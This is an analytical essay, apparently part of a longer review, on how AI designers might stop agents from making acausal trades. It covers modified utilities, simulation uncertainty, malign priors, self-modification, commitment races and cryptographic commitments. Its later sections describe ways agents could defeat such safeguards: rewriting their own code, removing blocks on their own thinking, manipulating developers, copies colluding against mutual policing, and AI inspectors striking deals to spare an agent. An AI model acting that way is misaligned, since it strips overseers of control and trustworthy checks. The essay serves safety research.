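Armstrong was also interested because designers might be able to turn some acausal trades on and others off. He doesn't say how, but one could try subtracting only a fraction k of the baseline, so that the utility is p − kE(p | ¬X). Mutual cooperation is then worth 10(1 − k), and when k is above 0.9 this is less than the 1 from defecting. At k = 0.95, Clippy refuses a deal for ten paperclips but accepts one for a hundred, which is still worth 5. This method selects deals by how many paperclips they offer, and there is no reason to think the most generous offers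 are the least harmful.

A designer who wanted to block only Stapley could subtract just the paperclips that Stapley would have made without X. The agent would then have to work out who made which paperclips, and Stapley could evade the rule by getting somebody else to make them. Controlling who can observe X would be simpler. If the designers let an approved partner see whether the signal got through, that partner can make its favours depend on X, and those favours regain their value. Partners who can't find out remain excluded. But the designers can approve only partners that a message can reach, and any of those partners might tell others whether the signal got through.

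Designers may be able to get two agents to contribute to the same result without a trade. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, that must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each cares only about what happens if the other is off. Alice wants to give the correct x-coordinate and otherwise have little impact, and Bob wants the same for the y-coordinate. In the worlds Alice cares about, Bob is off and the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so her answer changes little and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way, and since both are actually on, the laser hits. The arrangement works only while neither can see the other. If Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour would become undefined.

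## Changing what the agent believes about where it is

Armstrong's modified utility p′ doesn't cancel favours from a simulating agent, which knows that the simulated agent is running and can reward it by changing what happens inside the simulation. If an agent thinks it may be in such a simulation, pleasing the simulating agent is an ordinary causal act.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.2 to being a copy in a simulation. If it is a copy, doing what the simulating agent wants earns it 10. If it is the original, doing the same thing costs it 1. Complying is then worth

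0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

and refusing is worth 0, so CDT, EDT and FDT all favour complying. The original has the same evidence as the copy and reasons the same way, so it complies too, in a world that the simulating agent can't reach. The simulating agent gets what it would have gotten from an acausal trade, although the agent considered only the effects of its own act.

### Two games with uncertain players

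Uncertainty about location can have this effect without any simulation, as two examples in *Open Problems with Myopia* show. One is a variant of the button game. Pressing still earns the agent +1, but it now takes 10 from every agent in an episode after the 1,000th, instead of from the next agent alone. An agent that knows it is in episode 5 will press. An agent that doesn't know its episode might be one of those that lose. If L is the probability that it is in the late group, then

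EU(press) = 1 − 10L

and refraining is worth 0, so the agent refrains if L is above 10%. If it considers every episode equally likely, a run of 1,112 episodes is long enough to make it refrain.

An agent that is actually in episode 5 then gives up a point and spares agents a thousand episodes later. It does this only to protect itself, though it looks as if it has made a deal with them. The calculation assumes that a late agent's own press hurts it. If a late agent were hurt only by other agents' presses, a CDT agent would press, as in the original game.

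The other example is a game between Alice and Bob that resembles the prisoner's dilemma. There is a 50% chance that their actions are swapped, so that Alice gets the reward she would have had if she had done what Bob tried to do, and Bob did what she tried to do. The table gives Alice's payoff without the swap, followed by her average payoff with it:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
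| Alice cooperates | 1 → 1 | −1 → 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 2 → 0.5 | −1 → −1 |

Without the swap, Alice never does worse by defecting, though this isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma because she gets −1 against a defector whether or not she cooperates. With the swap, cooperating is better whatever Bob does, so Alice cooperates even if she is sure that he will defect and sees no connection between his choice and hers.

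Cooperating can be better whatever Bob does even if the chance of a swap is below 50%. The chance has to be above one third with these payoffs, and above one in eleven, or about 9%, with the payoffs from the staples and paperclips game. Hubinger and his coauthor compare the swap to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Selfish people behind the veil have a reason to choose rules that are good for others.

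### Discounting unrealistic worlds

In 2017 Armstrong proposed a fix for the case that p′ doesn't cover. The agent would value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, will last for a specified number of trillions of years, and limits how fast information can move. Its utility would be constant in any other world, so it would act as if it were in such a universe. Armstrong thought that a simulation detailed enough to meet this description would be indistinguishable from the real world, and that the people in it would matter morally.

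This agent ignores all miracles. If the voice of God came booming out of every electron, the agent would put it down to an unlikely quantum fluke. Armstrong thought that designers might not want an agent to be so incompetent in strange worlds, so he also suggested a graded version, in which they multiply its utility by a realism weight r(w). The weight is about 1 for a very plausible world w and much lower for a miraculous or clearly simulated one. If r is the weight for the simulation in the example above, complying is worth

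0.2 × r × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 2r − 0.8

At r = 1 this is 1.2, so the agent complies, and at r = 0.1 it is −0.6, so the agent refuses. The choice changes at r = 0.4.

A simulating agent with more resources can overcome the discount. If it offers 100 instead of 10, complying is worth 1.2 again at r = 0.1. Armstrong therefore recommends a bounded utility function that lets an agent get within 10% of the maximum without much difficulty. Then nobody can promise the agent vastly more than it could get in the real world.

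As long as the agent can't change r(w) by its own actions, the weight has the same effect as a change in its prior. At r = 0.1, the agent acts as if its chance of being in a simulation were about 2.4% instead of 20%. If it then sees something a thousand times likelier in a simulation than in the real world, the weighted odds go from 1 to 40 to 25 to 1, and it complies. Armstrong wanted the agent to be able to function in a simulation once it had enough evidence that it was in one. This concession seems fairly safe. The simulating agent can get its copy to comply by showing it such evidence, but the copy's compliance no longer implies that the original will comply, because the original hasn't seen the evidence.

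Deciding what r(w) should rate is harder. When Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent, the money still goes into a box in the ordinary world, where physics is normal and r is about 1. The discount affects this case only if r rates the agent's immediate surroundings and ignores the world that contains the computer. Even then, a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the simulated agent or the real one takes one box unless r is below 0.001.

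Armstrong accepts that any solution that stops an agent from acting as if it were in a simulation will hurt the agent if it is in one. The agent with r = 0.1 loses 10 whenever it is a copy. By its original utility function, it does 1.2 worse on average than an agent that complies.

### Acting on the most probable world

Another approach is to have the agent plan for only one world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI that has many world-models, each predicting the observations and rewards that will follow from its actions. BoMAI updates the probability of each model as it learns more. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model, then acts to maximize its reward in that episode as if that model were certainly true.

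*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that planning this way might avoid both acausal trade and uncertainty about location. In the running example, the agent acts on the 80% hypothesis and refuses. It would also refuse a reward of ten million, which is large enough to outweigh a realism weight of 0.1.

Kokotajlo, who said he had only skimmed the paper by Cohen and colleagues, didn't think this helped much. In his view, it works for an agent that thinks it might be in a simulation but probably isn't, and doesn't help one that thinks it probably is. The reply conceded most of this but maintained that uncertainty might be undesirable in some sense.

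Kokotajlo's objection seems right, and the method makes things worse when the agent puts the chance of a simulation above 50%. At 51%, an ordinary agent will still refuse if the original would lose more than about 10.4 by complying. An agent that plans on the most probable model will comply however large that loss is.

The 50% line also applies only when there are two models. Suppose the 80% for the real world is divided equally among eight models that differ in some detail of physics, while the simulation hypothesis is a single model with 20%. Each of the eight has only 10%, so the simulation hypothesis is the most probable single model, and the agent acts on it even though it thinks that hypothesis is probably false. Designers would have to control both how the agent divides up the possibilities and how likely it finds them.

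BoMAI was designed to avoid seeking power, not to refuse acausal trades. It runs in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the door opens, so nothing it does to the outside world can affect its reward before then. But it has to learn this, and another model might fit its experience equally well. The agent might think its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing, which somebody outside could later tamper with.

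To deal with this, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, use a prior that penalises each model for the memory it needs during an episode. Apart from a factor for the size of the program, the prior weight of a model ν is proportional to

β^Space(ν)

where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that leaves the outside world frozen until the door opens. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually use only models in which it can't affect its current reward through the outside world.

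The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true one. The paper offers only preliminary evidence for this assumption. It compares ten simple control tasks and finds that larger environments tended to need wider neural networks. A network 20 units wide was enough for an environment described by two numbers, while two environments described by 24 numbers needed networks 400 and 1,600 units wide. The proof also covers only the long run, and the agent is far too demanding to build, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

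The memory penalty might also count against simulation hypotheses, if representing a simulating agent takes extra memory. But a model could also be a short program that contains aliens who make good predictions. Cohen paid prizes for comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the paper, and Wei Dai won the largest, $120, for this objection. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, won $35 for suggesting that the simulated aliens could produce fast approximations of simple world-models.

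If the agent is in a simulation but acts on a model in which it isn't, it loses the whole reward, however large. If it acts on the simulation model, the copy does well but the original is worse off.

### Do simple hypotheses favour simulating agents?

These objections apply an argument that Christiano made in 2016 about the Solomonoff prior, an idealised way of assigning probabilities by simplicity. The prior considers every program that could have printed the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, regardless of how long it takes to run. Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign", because some of the short programs contain agents who want to influence whoever uses the prior.

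Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how this would work. A very short program can run a whole universe. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000, would be enough to specify the Game of Life (a grid of cells that follow simple rules), a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading off one cell. The inhabitants of that universe might realise that agents elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior. They could simulate those agents and control the cell's output. They would make it give accurate predictions until an important decision, and then whatever would make the agent act as they wished.

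Xu argues that a program can predict well and then turn malign without being any longer, because its inhabitants think of the switch themselves. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts well.

Xu adds that the information an agent has when it makes an important decision would come to at least a million bytes, so 1,000 bytes for an inhabited universe is small by comparison. But a program competes with others that predict equally well, so only the difference in length matters. A program 100 bytes longer than its rival has 2^800 times less weight. The inhabitants can make up some of this by concentrating on the agents they most want to influence. By Xu's rough guesses, they need to care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and one decision in a thousand. This would increase their influence by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which offsets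 only 30 to 40 bits of extra length.

The argument therefore works only if the simulation hypothesis saves length somewhere else. Cole Wyeth used to doubt that it could, but he partly accepts the idea in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had thought that if a good reasoner takes the simulation hypothesis seriously, we should too, and then there is no attack. He changed his mind after talking to several researchers at a conference, including Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and, above all, Sam Eisenstat.

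Wyeth was persuaded because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its observations might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so an ordinary hypothesis needs extra length to specify that they come from one particular observer on one inhabited planet. The hypothesis that agents are simulating the observer can leave out much of this information, because they would only bother to simulate decision makers. But it has to specify the physics of the simulators' universe, and Wyeth isn't sure whether that takes more bits than specifying the observer.

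He quotes a version from Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws of physics. A civilisation in one of them runs a trillion simulations of a planet in the other. The shortest program for each simulation is about as long as the one for the real planet, so the simulations together far outweigh it.

Wyeth also lists what the simulating civilisation would need. Its universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enormous computing power to spare, and they may also have to coordinate with rivals who want something else. The agent must be able to reason about this civilisation. As important moments pass without interference, the agent should gradually learn that it isn't in a simulation that anyone interferes with, though this could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably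 isn't malign in practice.

Others doubt that the argument works even in principle. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist wrote that the argument had never made sense. It seemed to require that understanding such a prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency.

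A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested considering only programs below a certain length and running time, which would still keep the total prediction error within a known limit. Another commenter objected that our universe uses computation so wastefully that these restrictions would rule it out as a hypothesis. The search might instead find a clever prediction program with goals of its own. Such a program could wait indefinitely and then make a false prediction at a crucial moment, because a limit on total error doesn't prevent a single error.

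The choice of prior may not be the main problem. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) thinks a more general argument works without Solomonoff induction. If so, an agent with another prior could face the same threat as long as it has reason to believe that someone is simulating agents like it.

### Refusing to be influenced

Another commenter on Wyeth's post saw this as a problem with decision theory. The simulating agents want influence, so they will only simulate an agent that would give in. An agent that would refuse can conclude that the simulators have no reason to simulate it. This resembles the first step of AFDT, with refusal as the default.

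A critic replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose anything, and that a planted hypothesis looks like any other belief. The agent's model may simply start to predict that most available actions lead to a utility of −10^10, without containing any evil aliens. The agent can't decide to ignore the threat unless it recognises this prediction as a threat. The suggested policy might work for an agent that understands who could be simulating it and why, but not for one whose model is a black box. AFDT avoids this difficulty by having the designers decide in advance where the agent believes it is, which assumes that they can control this belief.

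Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, is more hopeful about building a defence into the way an AI forms hypotheses. In her PreDCA proposal, an AI has to identify its user, partly by how tight the causal loop between them is. A questioner worried that a simulating agent could alter the simulated world so that the AI picked the wrong user. Kosoy replied that the simulation must match ordinary reality in everything the AI can see, or the AI's observations will refute it. The simulation therefore has to compute the user and the AI responding to each other, which leaves the loop as tight as before. She was more concerned that a simulation might contain only a coarse version of the user, which the AI wouldn't recognise as an agent.

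The questioner also doubted that any training procedure could guarantee safety, because there are so many possible attacks and hypotheses. Kosoy answered that a defence is still possible, since cryptographers have protocols that are immune to all attacks. The guarantees depend on the assumptions of the model and on some conjectures about computational hardness that she considers very likely. She hopes to turn her informal arguments into a theorem, or at least a well-supported conjecture.

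The comparison with cryptography rebuts the claim that a defender would have to foresee every attack. But a cryptographic proof starts from an exact statement of what the attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, and researchers have not yet agreed on either for simulating agents.

Kosoy also disagrees with people who think programmers won't control which hypotheses an AI considers. She argues that programmers have some control because they write specific code, which works well for some hypotheses and badly for others. But if an agent's prior excluded simulations and it were in one, it would go on predicting ordinary physics after the simulating agent had intervened, and its plans would fail.

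### Not thinking about distant minds

Yudkowsky proposes a broader ban in *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. He recommends that the first advanced AI not think about aliens at all unless its designers are extremely confident in its values and robustness. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail is in effect running one, which might escape from the model. The AI might also come to believe that it is probably in a simulation, or give in to blackmail by a superintelligence it has imagined. A detailed model of an alien civilisation could also contain beings who suffer.

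According to the entry, no known task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences. But a capable AI would naturally come across the subject, for example if somebody asked it why we see no signs of alien life. Designers would have to block that question and remove any reason the AI has to look into it.

One commenter on the entry doubted the danger. He argued that an AI with so much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, so it would have to judge its own robustness correctly anyway. The reply was that the proposal is meant for an AI that has a lot of computing power but deliberately uses only a fraction of it, while a hostile mind it modelled would not hold back in this way.

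*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a different problem. An AI that values human beings wants to be sure that its makers are human, and it notices that it can't think about distant superintelligences. Its makers may have blocked the thought to protect it, but a distant superintelligence posing as its makers could also have blocked it, so the AI removes the block to find out. The post suggests instead giving the AI a reliable "logical immune system", but acknowledges having no idea how to build one.

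This is only one scenario, and it depends on an AI that is already suspicious. The black-box problem is harder to avoid. A ban on thinking about aliens has no effect on a hypothesis that predicts terrible results for most actions without specifying who would cause them. Designers could widen the ban to cover any hypothesis that a simulating agent might have planted, but the AI would have to think about simulating agents to identify those hypotheses.

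If an AI that obeys the ban is in a simulation, it can't find out. It will treat anything the simulating agent does as noise or a faulty sensor, and however much evidence it collects, it will keep looking for an explanation among the hypotheses the ban allows.

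## Whether the refusal survives self-modification and other agents' commitments

An exclusion works only while the agent keeps it. A capable agent may be able to remove the exclusion from its own code or build a successor without it, and some agents that refuse acausal trade have a good reason to do so.

Suppose a CDT agent learns today that the predictor in Newcomb's problem will scan its code tomorrow and then fill the boxes. If the agent stays as it is, the predictor will see that it takes both boxes, and it will get $1,000. If it rewrites itself today to take only the opaque box, the predictor will see that instead, and it will get $1,000,000. The rewrite comes before the scan and causes the prediction, so CDT counts the whole gain of $999,000. If the predictor is right with probability q, the gain is

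1,000,000q − (1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000) = 2,000,000q − 1,001,000

This is positive when q is above 50.05%, the same accuracy above which an EDT agent takes one box. Before the scan, CDT and EDT agents would choose to be the same kind of agent, even though they would act differently after it.

The agent doesn't need access to its code to bind itself. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that pays $100, or even $100,000, for an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it will pay another $100 to do so, even though it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

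A CDT agent that expects no problems like Newcomb's has no reason to modify itself. In one test from *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an agent earns a point for making the same choice as a human. A CDT agent leaves itself alone because modifying itself would achieve nothing that its later choice couldn't. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI system's own programmers, who know its inner workings, might predict it with 90% accuracy. The system could therefore face a problem like Newcomb's during development.

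### What a CDT agent turns itself into

A CDT agent that can modify itself would not turn itself into an FDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine that somebody is about to copy a CDT agent and have it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. If it missed that chance and got another after the copying, it would not rewrite itself. Its goals would be the same, but changing itself would no longer cause the copy to change, even though the two are identical and will decide alike.

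Arbital calls the resulting agent "Son-of-CDT". In its example, a CDT agent becomes able to rewrite itself at 7am and faces Newcomb's problem at 9am. The successor takes one box if the predictor relies on a scan from 8am, but takes both if the scan is from 6am. The earlier scan is just as informative, since a good predictor can work out from it that the agent will rewrite itself and how. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents the successor builds will keep the same 7am cutoff.

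The clock is only a rough guide, because what matters is whether the rewrite can affect the prediction. The table shows how each kind of agent treats a party that rewards it for cooperating:

| How the other party predicts the agent | CDT | CDT's successor | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a scan or copy made after the rewrite | Refuses | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| From a scan or copy made before the rewrite | Refuses | Refuses | Cooperates |
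| Without any causal contact | Refuses | Refuses | Cooperates |

*Open Problems with Myopia* therefore goes too far in saying that CDT agents will modify themselves to accept acausal trades. Clippy's rewrite can't affect Stapley, so Clippy's successor still defects. The successor does cooperate with copies made of it later and with anyone who reads its new code. This is a problem for designers who want copies of an AI system to police one another, because copies made after the rewrite will collude.

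A CDT agent wouldn't build a full FDT successor, even though one would earn more from a predictor that used the 6am scan. At 7am the agent regards that prediction as settled, so it expects a successor that takes both boxes to earn $1,000 more whatever the prediction was.

The successor also remains vulnerable to what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. A researcher has the agent's original code and a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent could rewrite itself in advance to refuse, but the researcher is predicting its behavior from the old code, which the rewrite can't affect. If the agent assumes that the virus is coming anyway, resolving to refuse would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It might therefore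 pay up to $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses.

### Which exclusions last

As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, FDT is stable in fair problems, meaning that an FDT agent has no reason to stop using it. A problem is fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, not on how it decides.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves something similar for UDT. It says that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it. For every policy that involves rewriting oneself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the two policies are equally good, and since UDT has already compared all the policies, it can't gain anything by rewriting itself.

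Their proof covers the later version of UDT, in which an agent chooses a whole policy at once. In the original version, the agent chooses one response at a time and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice and $5 for pressing red twice. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, so it would do better to adopt the later version. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches, but the rules with the strongest case for stability accept acausal trades.

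Armstrong says that an AFDT agent would try to design a successor that doesn't use AFDT. It has a reason to do so in the two-message game, where, with the numbers used earlier, honest Oracles expect 0.5 and colluding ones 0.99. If the partner can read the successor's code, the agent gains 0.49 by building a successor that always sends the deal message. AFDT's first step doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the output of AFDT wherever somebody predicts it, and the successor doesn't run AFDT. The partner's response to the successor is therefore an ordinary effect of building it.

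A false belief can keep an AFDT agent from seeing what it would gain by rewriting itself. In Newcomb's problem, an AFDT agent whose default is to take both boxes expects $1,000 and has the same reason a CDT agent has to rewrite itself. If its default is to take one box, it expects the million to be there anyway and sees no need to rewrite itself. It then keeps its exclusion, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Armstrong advises making sure that neither training nor the Oracle's own reasoning has removed AFDT.

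An LCDT agent ignores its influence on its later decisions, so it sees no benefit in rewriting itself. Hubinger and Shimi assume that it will do nothing, because that takes the least effort. But an indifferent agent will rewrite itself for a trivial reason, such as saving some electricity. Its indifference also depends on somebody having marked the predictor as an agent. If a simple machine scans the code and fills the boxes, LCDT doesn't cut the path from the rewrite to the money. The agent then expects to gain the full $1,000,000 by turning itself into a one-boxer, because it also believes that the rewrite won't change which boxes it takes.

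Armstrong's modified utility p′ should last longer, at least in an FDT agent. An agent judges a new goal by its current one. If Clippy went back to valuing all paperclips, it would trade with Stapley, and under p′ that trade is worth 0 while defecting is worth 1. So Clippy has a reason to keep p′. In a CDT agent the subtracted term is a constant, so the agent loses nothing by dropping it and might do so to avoid computing it.

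The realism weight r(w) gets the same protection, because an agent that cares little about simulated worlds has no reason to build a successor that cares more. Beliefs are partly protected too, since an agent that is sure it isn't in a simulation expects a successor with doubts to waste effort on them. But if the agent notices that somebody has blocked it from considering the question, it may want to know why.

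### Making a refusal last

An agent that can change its own decision rule may still keep a bad one. Arbital gives the example of Alphabetical Decision Theory, which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent following it would keep it rather than switch to causal or logical decision theory, because "alphabetical" comes first. Designers who want a permanent refusal therefore have to give the agent some reason to keep refusing, or prevent it from changing, but they don't have to show that refusing is rational.

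Designers could make refusal one of the agent's goals. Suppose Clippy uses FDT and loses K units of utility whenever it does a favour because of a prediction. Cooperating with Stapley is then worth 10 − K and defecting is worth 1, so Clippy refuses if K is above 9. If the offer were 1,000 paperclips, K would have to be above 999. To cover every offer, the goal has to take priority over any number of paperclips, or the value of paperclips has to have an upper limit. Such an agent would do worse by its own standards if it built a successor that trades. The designers would still have to define what counts as a favour done because of a prediction, and the agent would have to keep that definition as its understanding of the world changed. Demski and colleagues warn that a desirable property is unlikely to last by itself, because any argument that it will last depends on other properties that must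 last too.

Storing the code where the agent can't alter it would block the most direct way to remove the refusal. But the agent might still write a new program, hire somebody like Arbital's assistant, or persuade its developers to change the code. Demski and colleagues warn that an AI system might remove its safeguards by manipulating people as well as by modifying itself.

Current training methods may help with the rest of the list in *Open Problems with Myopia*, but not with preventing self-modification. A commenter on the post expects ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward, to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and refuse counterfactual muggings, given suitable training environments. But the commenter thinks it would be hard to guarantee that these agents won't modify themselves later, because long-term values seem likely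 to dominate once an agent has reasoned for long enough.

Outside enforcement works on a CDT agent because a penalty is an ordinary effect of its act. Suppose the operators inspect the agent before the Newcomb scan and catch a rewrite with probability d. If they only restore the old code, the rewrite is still worth (1 − d) × $999,000, so the agent will keep trying. They also need a penalty F such that

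d × F > (1 − d) × $999,000

With d at 0.9, F must exceed $111,000. The stability proof for UDT doesn't apply here, because it assumes that nobody punishes an agent just for rewriting itself. The operators' main difficulty is finding inspectors who won't make deals with the agent. If the inspectors are other AI systems that trade acausally, they may let it go unpunished.

### Commitment races

An agent that keeps its exclusion still has to deal with agents that make commitments. According to LessWrong, acausal trade itself can be described as each side committing to cooperate, with reason to think the other is doing the same.

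Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other, even though both would benefit from learning more before committing.

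Whether an agent moves "first" depends on how much it has learned about its rivals' commitments when it makes its own choice, not on clock time. An agent that works out what a distant rival has committed to, and then responds, has moved second even if the rival won't exist for a million years.

Two agents that make commitments without knowing about each other may both regret it. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each resolves to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, they are committed to war.

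Damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo thinks they could be more common among AI systems, which can bind themselves by changing their code. An agent also can't bluff if others can observe its thoughts. He called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, though a year later he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

### Is refusing everything a winning commitment?

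In the staples and paperclips game, "refuse every deal" is a fairly safe commitment. Clippy can make it without thinking about any partner, and two agents that both make it get 1 each without a fight. It also discourages threats. Suppose Stapley has to give up a staple to destroy ten of Clippy's paperclips. If Stapley foresees that Clippy won't give in, it has no reason to make the threat, since carrying it out would only lose it a staple. But unlike a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel to make the other driver swerve, Clippy wins nothing from the other agent by refusing, and it gives up the 10 it could have had from a trade.

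Clippy also loses its ten paperclips if Stapley committed to the threat before considering how Clippy would respond. And a rival might regard refusal as a kind of bullying and have committed to punishing it.

Some games have no outcome that counts as refusing. Suppose that in Chicken, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. Both lose 10 if they crash, and neither gains or loses if both swerve. An AFDT agent whose default is to drive straight supposes that its rival foresees this and swerves, so it drives straight, and two such agents crash. An agent whose default is to swerve supposes that its rival drives straight, so it swerves and loses 1. Choosing the default therefore amounts to entering the commitment race on the agent's behalf.

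Arbital suggests a more moderate kind of refusal for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects it. A player who considers $5 fair accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

An offer of $4 succeeds about 83% of the time and leaves the proposer with $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. So the proposer gains nothing by making an unfair offer, and players with slightly different ideas of fairness still usually reach an agreement. This is an informal proposal, and nobody has derived "fair" from first principles.

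### Do advanced agents have to race?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (Knight Lee, April 2025) argues that a superintelligence (ASI) could avoid the problem of commitment races, and that agents don't have to hurry. In Lee's account, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before simulating its rivals and before its own reasoning requires too much computation for them to simulate. Lee's solution includes a refusal: before simulating anyone, a civilisation should bind itself never to give in to threats, and to do any aggressor half as much harm as the aggressor does to it.

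Lee also proposes a way to limit the damage when commitments clash. Two agents each commit to a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. If both demand 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. If both demand D%, the same rule leaves each with

200 − 3D

per cent of the pie. A small overlap is therefore cheap, but at 60% each side keeps only 20%, and at two thirds nothing is left. Lee expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this.

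Within a day, Lee had lowered the estimated chance that the solution works to 75%. The solution requires each agent to decide on a commitment without accidentally imagining its rival accurately enough for the rival to influence it. Three days later, Lee reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent turns itself into something like a rock with an ultimatum written on it, which nobody can bargain with. Everyone else could refuse to give in, but they might do better to add an exception for any such agent that made its ultimatum without knowing about the exception. Giving in to that agent gains them something and doesn't encourage others to become rocks. An agent that commits early and knows very little might then win after all. The same exception would weaken a policy of refusing every deal.

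A commenter expected fair outcomes for a different reason. Refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, and if many unfair agents did this, others would learn to suspect all rocks. Lee thought this might be a better explanation, but it works only if the refusal influences agents that may be too simple to simulate the refusing agent. Lee suggested that these simpler agents might still be able to imagine some of the simpler algorithms behind the refusing agent's decisions.

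Some researchers who study updatelessness doubt that advanced agents will solve the problem by themselves. An agent can be very good at problems that involve only itself and still be bad at commitment races, and it may commit before it has thought about them. Becoming updateless doesn't remove the difficulty, because an updateless agent chooses whatever policy looks best under its prior. With the Chicken payoffs above, it commits to driving straight if its prior probability that its rival will swerve is above 90%. If that probability is 95%, the agent will still drive straight after it learns that this rival never swerves.

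## Zero-knowledge proofs and what they could certify about a decision procedure

A policy of refusing every deal discourages threats only if others can tell that the agent has it. The agent could publish its source code, but then an extortionist could read everything else about how it decides, such as how large a threat has to be before it gives in. It would be safer for the agent to use commitment schemes and zero-knowledge proofs, two cryptographic tools that could let it prove that it refuses while keeping the rest of the program secret. Nobody seems to have published a protocol that uses them to certify a refusal of acausal trade, but protocols for secret auctions and secret software do something similar.

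### Fixing a program without revealing it

A commitment scheme lets a sender fix a value now and reveal it later. It must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the value from the commitment, and binding, so that the sender can't later open the commitment to a different value.

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) builds a simple scheme for committing to a single bit. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. For example, with the prime 23 and the public numbers 2 and 3, the sender commits to a 0 by picking a secret exponent and publishing 2 raised to that exponent, modulo 23. To commit to a 1, she uses 3 instead of 2.

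Suppose she publishes 9. This could be 2⁵, since 32 leaves a remainder of 9, or 3². Both are equally likely, so the 9 reveals nothing about the bit. She opens the commitment by revealing her exponent, which anyone can check.

To cheat, she would need to know both exponents, 5 and 2. From these she could work out that 3 is the eighth power of 2 modulo 23. Finding such an exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem. It takes a few seconds by hand with a prime as small as 23, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to solve it with suitable large primes. The two public numbers must also come from a random draw that the sender doesn't control, because otherwise she could choose the second as a known power of the first.

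A program is a string of bits, so an agent could commit to its program in this way, one bit at a time. Other schemes commit to the whole program at once. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, write the commitment to a system M as

c = Com(M; r)

where r is a random number. The owner opens it by revealing M and r, and anyone can then recompute c. Without r, someone with a short list of likely programs could compute the commitment for each and see which one matched.

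No amount of computing power would reveal the bit in the bit scheme, because 9 is a power of both numbers. But an agent that could compute large discrete logarithms could open its commitment as either 0 or 1. Canetti and colleagues note that quantum computers could probably do this, and that cryptographers have other hard problems to use instead. The choice of problem matters more than usual here, because the agent making the commitment may be much more capable than whoever checks it.

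### Proving knowledge of a secret

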